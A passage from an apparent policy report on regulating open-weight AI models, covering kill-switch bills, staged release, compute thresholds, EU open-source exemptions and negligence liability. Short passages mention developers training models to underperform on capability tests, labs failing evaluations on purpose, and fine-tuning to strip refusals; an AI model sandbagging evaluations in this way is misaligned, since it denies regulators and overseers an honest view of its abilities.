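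The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, takes a broader approach. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a developer to use that ability on a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Senator John Kennedy also planned to introduce a kill-switch bill in September (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

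The effect on open weights depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the service the developer runs, Amazon could comply by being ready to switch off Ergo on its own cloud. If it is every running copy, Amazon would lose the required ability to shut Ergo down as soon as someone downloaded the weights, even if Ergo never harmed anyone. Congress could settle the question by adopting SB 1047's wording on control, but a shutdown order would then leave private copies running.

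### Whether such rules ban open release

Critics say that duties like these amount to an undeclared ban on open release. In a headline, Techdirt accused Anthropic of opposing a ban on open models while wanting to "Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The article also argues that restrictions would lead the world's programmers to build on Chinese models, as earlier programmers built the internet on Linux, a free operating system.

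Some of these rules amount to a ban on open-weight release, but others do not. A duty to shut down every copy is a ban because no publisher can meet it, however safe the model is. A licence that depends on what the model can do still leaves room for release. For example, a developer could filter dangerous biology out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and the resulting model might pass a test of biological risk even after fine-tuning.

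Supporters of regulation usually reply that the rules cover only the most capable models. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said it dealt with "only the handful of companies" that develop the most advanced ones. This answers the concern for students, small companies and most academic researchers, but not for Amazon or Meta, which publish large models. The group of covered developers will also grow if the test is a fixed level of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a leading closed model within about three months, so a test based on the best models of summer 2026 would have applied to open models by that autumn.

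Some supporters of such rules would accept that result because they think nobody should publish a model with those abilities. They should then argue openly for a ban, which Congress could debate and limit. A shutdown duty that developers cannot meet also prevents open release, but it hides that decision in a technical requirement.

### Staged release and safe harbours

A less drastic option is *staged release*, in which a developer widens access in steps and looks for problems before the final step. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it initially considered too risky to publish in full. It released a version with 124 million weights in February and larger ones in May and August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

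Developers now more often release a model through an API first and publish the weights later. Moonshot waited 11 days before publishing the weights of Kimi K3, which is probably too short a time for problems to surface. Meta opened access to Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026 and disclosed a security incident on 5 August, 27 days later. If Meta had published the weights after 11 days, outsiders would already have had them when they learned of the incident.

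A law could require a longer interval, such as 60 or 90 days. Testers would need the weights from the start, because an API mainly shows how the model behaves with its safeguards on. The developer could give the weights to CAISI, but sharing them more widely risks a leak. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Staged release also needs an authority that can stop the final step, because otherwise a developer can complete the waiting period, ignore the test results and publish the weights anyway.

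Another option is a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects companies from a legal penalty if they meet certain conditions. Congress could, for example, protect developers from penalties for releasing models that had passed approved tests. More developers would then volunteer for testing, and those that declined could still publish. But the protection would have to end if the developer hid evidence of danger or the tests became badly out of date.

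*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a Manhattan Institute paper by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes an unusual version of approval before release that would increase the number of open releases. The leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Under the proposal, a laboratory that accepts this protection must publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The goal is to give developers an American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek, with releases they can plan around.

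The exchange is a promising way to improve testing because it gives a company a reason to accept an evaluation before taking an irreversible step. Its weak point is the schedule, since failing a model delays a release that customers expect, and the laboratory may lose its antitrust protection if it has nothing else to publish. Congress would need to excuse a laboratory that misses a date because its model failed, while making sure that the laboratory does not fail evaluations on purpose to keep its best work closed. The proposal also does not cover developers outside the agreement, including Moonshot and any American company that does not want the protection.

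## Compute thresholds

A law that covers only the most advanced models needs a way to identify them. Most such laws so far use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A *compute threshold* is the amount above which legal duties apply. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 operations, and California, New York and Illinois use 10^26. These thresholds separated the leading models from the rest fairly well when lawmakers chose them, but much less well by December 2026.

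### Why lawmakers count operations

The main advantage of using training compute as a threshold is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists. A large training run takes months of planning, and the developer has to reserve the chips in advance. Capability tests come later because they require a model. Early notice is especially useful for open-weight models because developers cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

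Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate, and for years it tracked capability well. Developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text, both of which increase the number of operations. Epoch AI therefore describes compute as a useful proxy for capability. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that compute is easier to police than data or algorithms, because large training runs need buildings full of chips that draw a lot of power, and governments can restrict who gets the chips.

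*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, then using tests and risk assessments to decide what the developer must do. Even supporters of thresholds don't claim that compute measures danger.

### Estimating a model's training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of *active* weights (those the model uses for any one token), and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each training token. Predicting the next token takes two, because the model multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change takes about four more.

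DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, uses all its 405 billion weights for every token and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's model took more than eleven times as much compute, yet DeepSeek-V3 did better on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own comparison.

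Using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion weights as N would give about 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and well over the EU's threshold.

Kimi K3's model card lists 104 billion active weights, which implies about 6.2 × 10^11 operations per training token. K3 would therefore reach 10^25 operations after 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 after 160 trillion. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use as examples two much smaller models trained on 36 trillion tokens. The same amount of text would put K3 at 2.2 × 10^25 operations, so it is probably above the European threshold and below the American one.

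The formula leaves out some later training, and counting it might change that answer. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The developer has to count the operations used to generate the attempts and to learn from them.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it achieved. For example, one image generator in the Commission's guidelines used 200,000 chip-hours at half of a top speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 10^23 operations in total. The Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 operations may have passed 10^25.

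### The thresholds in force

The lower of the EU AI Act's two levels covers *general-purpose* models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This compute threshold is low enough that a model with 7 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens exceeds it, at 6.3 × 10^23 operations.

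The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classes it as posing *systemic risk*. Its developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Publishing the weights under an open-source licence doesn't remove these duties, though it exempts developers of less powerful models from some paperwork.

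The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate compute before the main training run begins, so notice can arrive months before release. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

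The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it isn't among the most advanced. The European Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time, so Meta would now have a good case for Llama 3.1 405B. The developer can't rely on safeguards in this argument, which is a sensible rule for open weights because users can remove the safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, according to its *General FAQ*, but for an open model this may come too late.

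The American laws are more rigid. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The figure is part of the definition, so a model just below it falls outside the law however capable it is. Developers of frontier models must publish a report when they release one, and must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Large developers, which in California means those with revenue over $500 million a year, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Illinois also requires them to have independent audits.

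| Model | Estimated training compute | EU, 10^25 | California, New York and Illinois, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Kimi K3 | 2.2 × 10^25, if it trained on 36 trillion tokens | Probably above | Probably below |

### How the rules count modifications

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is 1.1 × 10^24 operations, equivalent to further training on almost 5 trillion tokens. If the person doing the fine-tuning doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

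The one-third rule is meant to exempt nearly everyone who adapts an open model. It also exempts the modifications that matter most for safety, because someone could strip a model's safeguards or train it to attack power stations using far less than a third of the original compute. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, for example, used 300 million tokens. Training DeepSeek-V3 on that much text would take about 6.7 × 10^19 operations, or 0.002 per cent of its original compute.

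The guidelines implicitly leave such cases to the original developer. One reason they give for the one-third limit is that a developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. By the same reasoning, it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A company that publishes a model with systemic risk should therefore test versions that others could cheaply make from it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

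When someone continues training an existing model, the compute already used to train it counts toward their total. A company that trained DeepSeek-V3 with another 7 × 10^24 operations would reach a total of 1.03 × 10^25 and would have to notify the Commission. But if several groups modified the model in turn, each using a fifth of the compute behind the version it started from, none would pass the one-third limit, even though after six rounds the model's total training compute would be about three times the original.

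California also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that of the original training run, but its law covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model above that threshold has no duties under the law.

### Why the thresholds are failing

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used under 10^26 operations. He did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), while discussing other ways to limit AI progress. The operation count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

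By California's definition, then, most of the year's Claude models weren't frontier models. Anthropic may still have duties because of its largest ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that since the claim covers only "most" models, Mythos and Fable could still have used more than 10^26 operations. But an open-weight developer with one excellent, efficient model might have no duties under the state laws.

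The main cause is that developers keep getting the same ability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. Earlier estimates were closer to threefold a year, which would make it about 25 months. At either rate, a fixed threshold soon misses models whose abilities would have required compute well above it when the law passed.

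Distillation widens the gap, because the EU doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher toward the student's total. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 300 billion active weights, using 5 × 10^25 operations, and never releases it. The company then uses the teacher to generate 2 trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes two operations per weight per token, so this adds 1.2 × 10^24 operations to the student's total. Training a student with 30 billion active weights on 20 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, adds another 3.6 × 10^24. The student's official total is 4.8 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. If the company made the teacher's text public, the compute used to generate it wouldn't count either.

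New York's legislature tried to close this gap in June 2025 by passing a bill that also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the state's definition close to California's.

Training compute also excludes the computing power used to run a model. Many recent models can do better by working on a problem for longer, and users can run several attempts and keep the best. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to such *reasoning models* and to reinforcement learning, though the timing doesn't prove that these changes caused the acceleration. With an open model, users decide how much computing power to use on each task, regardless of how much was used to train the model.

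Compute thresholds miss efficient models but cover a growing number of ordinary ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass it within months.

The usual remedy is to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Ansari cites a recommendation of 10^26. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April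 it had still not committed to a change.

Kaplan's disclosure makes it hard to defend simply raising the threshold. At 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover most of the Claude models of 2026, and the Commission would have to designate them one by one. Lowering the threshold would cover efficient models, but also many that pose no unusual danger. No single threshold avoids both errors, because two models with the same compute can differ so much in ability.

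Regulators also depend on what developers report. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to check a compute figure, or to tell whether a developer has split a training run to stay below a limit. An open model is easier to check in one respect, because anyone can count its weights, but the file doesn't show how many tokens the model was trained on.

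### What could replace compute

A law could still use compute but set the threshold relative to other models. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would cover only about 14 to 16 models a year, which is a manageable number. It would still miss efficient models, and a developer couldn't tell whether its model was covered without knowing how much compute its competitors had used.

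*Capability tests* come closest to measuring what a regulator cares about. A developer can run them only once the model exists, but can still do so before release. Individual tests stop distinguishing between models as models reach top marks, so a law that named one would soon need amending. Ho and colleagues offer a partial solution by statistically combining many tests to place models on one scale, even if the models haven't all taken the same tests. A law could set a level on such a scale and allow tests to be replaced as they became too easy.

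However, a general scale can miss a dangerous specialism. A model that is poor at science but excellent at breaking into networks might get a middling score, so separate limits for hacking and biology would be better for open-weight releases. Developers could evade these limits by training a model to do badly on the test and letting users restore the ability later with a little fine-tuning. Examiners can counter this by fine-tuning the model themselves, but a start-up could hardly afford tests as thorough as OpenAI's on gpt-oss. Testing would be fair to small developers only if the government did the expensive part.

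*Developer size* is the easiest trigger to apply, since a company knows its revenue before it trains anything. The three state laws use revenue to decide which frontier developers face heavier duties. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that a federal discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would exempt every developer with revenue of $50 million or less. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that the choice of which companies to cover remains important as California puts SB 53 into practice.

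Revenue is a poor basis for a threshold on open-weight models, because a developer that gives its model away may earn little, which does not make the model any safer. Spending on research and computing is a better guide, because leading models are still expensive to develop and spending includes the failed experiments that compute thresholds leave out. Companies could hide some of their spending by splitting the work among affiliates or renting computing from a friendly supplier, though auditors have experience with such tricks. A spending threshold would exempt small developers, but it would also miss a small group that cheaply improved somebody else's open model.

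*Prediction loss* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Researchers often report *perplexity* instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 4 in this example.

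In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects efficiency gains that compute does not, because a better training method produces a lower loss from the same number of operations. A developer can also forecast loss fairly well before a run and measure it long before release.

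Kaplan replied that loss has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. It is measured after a model's first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches the model much of what makes it useful. A laboratory could stop the first stage just short of the limit and do more reinforcement learning instead. Laboratories also measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that only the shapes of their curves can be compared. A regulator could fix that problem by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character. The regulator would need each model's version from before reinforcement learning, which many open-weight developers don't publish.

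| Trigger | When the developer knows | How to avoid it | Effect on a small open developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Distil from a larger model, use more efficient methods or understate the total | Usually exempt, even if its model is dangerous |
| Capability tests | After training, before release | Hide an ability that fine-tuning can restore | Covered if its model is dangerous, and may struggle to pay for tests |
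| Revenue or spending | Before training | Split the business or move costs elsewhere | Exempt, whatever its model can do |
| Prediction loss | Forecast before training, measured after its first stage | Rely on reinforcement learning | Exempt unless its model predicts text exceptionally well |

For open weights, the best arrangement is probably to use compute to decide who must give notice and capability tests to decide which releases to restrict. A law could require anyone planning to publish a model trained with more than 10^24 operations to tell the regulator, say, 60 days ahead, and the government could pay to test the models most likely to need restricting. DeepSeek-V3 would have required notice, while the model with 7 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would not. The threshold could be low because giving notice is almost no burden. However, it would have to keep falling as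 training became more efficient, and fine-tuning a published model for attacks would still use far too little compute to reach it.

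## Exemptions for open source in European law

In the European Union, a developer's duties also depend on its licence and on how it makes money from a release. Legislators developed these tests mainly for free software, but the tests now apply to model weights too. The three most important laws are the AI Act, which sets duties for developers of AI models; the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security requirements for software and connected devices; and the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault.

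All three concern products made available on the market. Their definitions of this are almost identical and cover supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays (Article 3(10) of the AI Act, Article 3(22) of the CRA and Article 4(7) of the directive). A free app can therefore be a commercial product, for example if the company that gives it away sells its users' data. A student who posts a program for others to try is normally not engaged in commercial activity. The definitions do not explain what makes an activity commercial, so developers have to rely on the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, and on guidance from the European Commission.

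### The AI Act

Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI *systems*, meaning finished applications such as a chatbot, unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's list of prohibited practices or have to meet its transparency rules. General-purpose *models* have a separate and narrower exemption in Articles 53(2) and 54(6):

| Duty of the developer | Article | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
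|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | 53(1)(a) | Exempt | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | 54 | Exempt | Applies |
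| Test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | 55 | Does not apply | Applies |

Under Recital 102, the exemption exists because a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information has already been transparent. Publishing weights reveals little about the training data, however, so the two duties about data and copyright remain. Because openness can replace some paperwork but does not reduce a model's danger, the exemption ends at systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations.

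The exemption therefore does little for the developers of the strongest open models. Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold, so Moonshot would have all the duties in the table whatever licence it used. Smaller foreign developers benefit more because they do not need a representative in the EU, but the Commission then has nobody there to contact about their models.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence fails if it permits only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses, or demands a further agreement once a product has a certain number of users. Moonshot's condition for large hosts would thus disqualify Kimi K3 even if the model were small. Developers may verify who their users are, but not in a way that discriminates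 unfairly, for example by country of origin. An American company that blocked downloads from certain countries could therefore lose the exemption.

The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, but not the training code or data. The exemption therefore requires less disclosure than the Open Source Initiative's definition does.

A developer that makes money from the model itself loses the exemption. Under the guidelines, this includes giving academics the model for free while charging businesses, requiring users to buy support, and offering the model only on the developer's own website alongside paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless it serves only the model's security. A developer may still sell optional support or a premium version with extra features, as long as the free model remains fully usable. The guidelines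 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Open-weight developers with little revenue therefore still face fines of up to €15 million, since the 3 per cent limit is higher only when turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission can also tell a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though for published weights this would mostly mean deleting the download page.

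The Commission prefers to hold technical discussions first and use its formal powers if those fail. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that the Commission sent its first information requests about three weeks after 2 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly received them. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised the enforcement as too weak.

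Parliament and the member states amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the new text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the open-source exemption. The rest of the legislative package is still under negotiation and concerns data protection and network security, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

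### The Cyber Resilience Act

Under the CRA, a manufacturer must design its product securely and fix security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Since 11 September 2026 it has also had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of turnover, according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*.

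The Commission's first draft, from 2022, already excluded free software supplied outside a commercial activity, but it treated charging for technical support, which many open-source developers live on, as a sign of commercial activity. Foundations argued in an open letter in April 2023 that the exclusion was too narrow (Taylor Wessing's *Cyber security and open source software in products with digital elements*). The version that Parliament worked on that summer did not satisfy them either. Van Gulik, writing for the Apache Software Foundation, complained in *Update on EU Software Regulation* of certification too early in the supply chain and unrealistic requirements for releases and contributions.

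The foundations mainly argued that unpaid projects were not the best placed to bear the work of certification. Van Gulik estimates that open-source code commonly makes up over 90 per cent of a commercial software package. They warned that if every unpaid project had to certify its code, some would stop publishing, and the companies that depend on them would have less secure products. Apache, Eclipse, Mozilla and others spent months making this case to Parliament, the Commission and national governments.

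They won large changes. Under the final text, people who contribute code to a project they do not control have no duties, and platforms have none merely for hosting other people's software. A company that sells a product must still make the whole product secure, including the free components. The legislators also created a role, the *open-source software steward*, for organisations such as the Apache Software Foundation.

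Article 3(14) of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, defines a steward as an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives lasting support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. Support can mean hosting the code or steering its development. Article 24 requires a steward to have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws and severe incidents. A steward cannot put the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, on the software. The European Commission notes that Article 64(10) exempts stewards from fines.

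In July 2026 the Commission published guidance on where commercial activity begins. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises it:

- Anyone who charges for the software itself is a manufacturer.
- A free version that is almost identical to a paid one is not on the market. A company that offers both has a steward's duties for the free version, while an individual has none.
- Selling optional support, training or advice does not make free software commercial, and neither does a donation link.
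- Free software does become commercial if its publisher uses it to make money from other products or services, or requires personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility.

It is unclear whether the CRA covers a file of weights. Article 3(4) defines software as computer code, whereas weights are numbers that a separate program uses. The CRA also covers only products that connect to a device or network, a condition the AI Act does not have (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The CRA can clearly cover an app that contains a model, and a business that builds an open model into its product has reporting duties, as it would if it used a commercial API (CMS, *AI in every product*).

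Article 3(48) defines open-source software as requiring source code that is "openly shared", meaning available to the public and not only to customers. Meshed Insights' *The CRA's Impetus To Openness* (2025) notes that this goes beyond the GPL, a free-software licence that guarantees source code only to people who receive the program. Model weights have no source code in the usual sense. The nearest equivalent is the training code and data, and few open-weight releases would qualify if a court required those.

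### The Product Liability Directive

It was unclear whether the 1985 product liability rules covered software. Article 4(1) of the new directive lists software as a product. Recital 13, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), adds that this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. But the recital says that information, such as "mere source code", is not a product. The directive does not mention model weights. A court could treat them as software because they determine what the program does, or as a component, which under Article 4(4) can be any intangible item built into a product.

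Article 2(2) excludes open-source software if its development or supply is not part of a business. According to recital 14, uploading software to an open repository is not enough to make it commercial, and the rules normally do not cover non-profit organisations. The rules do apply if the supplier charges a price or asks for personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

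The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A correction of May 2026, included in the consolidated text, changed this to "after 8 December", so products placed on the market on the 9th are also covered.

Suppose a university publishes a free model, and in January 2027 a company starts selling a heating controller that uses it. The model misreads a sensor, and a controller burns down a house. Under recital 15, the homeowner can claim from the company but not from the university, which never placed a product on the market. The company therefore has a good reason to test a free model before building it into a product.

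If the model came from a firm that published it as part of its business, that firm may also be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component (Article 8(1)(b)), and the owner can claim the full €200,000 from either company (Article 12(1)). The controller's maker can then try to recover the money from the model's developer, unless the developer was a small enterprise when it released the model and the two had agreed in a contract to waive that right. Someone who downloads a model from a public website usually has no such contract.

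### Three releases on the boundary

A university that trains a model with 7 billion weights, publishes it under the MIT licence and earns nothing from it may fall outside the AI Act, because the release is hardly a commercial activity. If the Act does apply, the university needs only the copyright policy and the summary of training content. The scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) fits poorly because it covers only models whose sole purpose is research, and anyone can use this one. The CRA does not treat the university as a manufacturer, though the university might become a steward if it supported the model for years so that businesses could use it. The liability directive does not cover the release.

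A company may publish a model's weights under the MIT licence to advertise the hosted version it sells through an API. If the model has no systemic risk, the company keeps the AI Act's exemption, because nobody has to buy the hosted version. Its position under the CRA is unclear. Hosting resembles the optional services that the guidance permits, but the free model also helps the company make money from another service. The liability directive probably applies, since recital 26 covers free products with a business purpose and mentions sponsoring campaigns as an example.

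A developer whose licence bans commercial use loses the AI Act's open-source exemption. One whose licence bans making weapons can keep it, because the Commission's guidelines accept safety restrictions that are proportionate and do not single out particular groups of users. Article 3(48) of the CRA, however, requires a licence with "all rights" to use the software freely and makes no exception for safety. On a literal reading, a model whose licence bans weapons work is not open source, and its publisher cannot be a steward. A university would still fall outside the CRA because it is not selling anything, but a hosting company could face a manufacturer's full duties. The Commission should close this gap because it penalises developers for trying to discourage misuse.

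| Release | AI Act, if no systemic risk | CRA, if it covers the release | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| University model under the MIT licence | Two duties at most | No duties, or a steward's | Excluded |
| Company's free weights, with paid hosting | Exempt from the paperwork | Manufacturer or steward | Probably covered |
| The same company, with a ban on weapons work | Exempt if the ban is proportionate | Probably a manufacturer | Probably covered |

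### Whether publishers of weights could be stewards

Stewardship would suit weights well in one respect, because it imposes only duties that a publisher can still carry out after losing control of the copies, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

The comparison with software does not hold for repairs. When Apache learns of a flaw in its web server, it publishes a fix, which users install to protect themselves. Someone who downloaded a model to attack networks has no such reason to switch to a safer version. Reporting flaws would still help defenders, but it would not remove the danger.

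The steward's light duties are also meant for organisations that do not profit directly from the software. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, describes stewards as foundations, non-profits or companies that support a project without directly commercialising it. Van Gulik writes that the legislators tried not to exempt open-source software that a single company controls. Moonshot, Amazon and Meta each control their own models, so exempting them from fines would be hard to justify.

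Stewardship is therefore workable for universities and non-profits that publish models without systemic risk, but it suits the strongest models poorly because they need testing before upload. The AI Act already draws a similar line, but a developer that only publishes a model below it has no duty to report incidents. A steward's duty could fill that gap with little added burden. It would not cover everyone, because only organisations can be stewards and most open-source projects do not have one, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The same is probably true of the thousands of altered models that individuals upload.

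## Liability for harm done with released weights

Liability can discourage a release without forbidding it or requiring an official to approve it. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to test the model, delay it or keep the weights private. Most of the relevant rules belong to *tort* law, which lets people claim money from whoever wrongfully injured them. In the United States, tort law comes mainly from state courts and applies to open-weight models without any new statute.

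No court appears to have held a publisher of weights liable for what someone else did with them. In July 2026, the law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* that there was "currently no precedent" on whether releasing a model that later enables a large attack is negligent.

### A hospital's claim

Suppose an American company publishes a model that refuses to help with hacking. A criminal downloads it, removes the refusals by fine-tuning and uses it to break into a hospital's network and encrypt the patient records. The hospital closes its emergency department for a week and loses $20 million. A patient dies in an ambulance on the way to another hospital. The criminal is abroad and has no money a court could reach, so the hospital and the patient's family sue the company for *negligence*. They have to prove duty, breach, causation and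 damage.

*Duty* means the company had to take reasonable care to avoid harming people like them. American courts seldom require anyone to protect strangers from criminals. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed shooting victims no duty to market handguns carefully, partly because it feared almost unlimited liability. The hospital could reply that a gun usually passes through a wholesaler and a shop, while the company gave its file directly to anyone who wanted it.

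*Breach* means that the company took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, following *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). If $2 million of extra work would have cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it would have prevented $5 million of expected harm, so skipping it was careless. The hospital could cite OpenAI's attempt to turn gpt-oss into an attacker's tool before releasing it as an example of what a careful developer does.

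*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. But a test report can also help the hospital's case if it shows that the developer knew what an altered version could do. The hospital's main difficulty is naming a precaution that would have worked. Fine-tuning easily removes refusals, and filtering the training data probably does little against hacking. The remaining options are to delay or cancel the release, and a court may hesitate to call a release careless when competitors publish similar models.

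*Causation* requires the hospital to show that the attack would probably not have happened without the release. Investigators must first establish which model the criminal used, which is hard if the copy ran privately and no host kept logs. The company can then argue that the criminal could have used another model. In the earlier invented example of marginal risk, criminals use the new model in 60 attacks on hospitals, 56 of which would have happened anyway. The chance that the release made the difference for any one hospital is 4 in 60, or about 7 per cent. Courts normally require more than 50 per cent, so all 60 hospitals could lose, even though the release caused four of the attacks.

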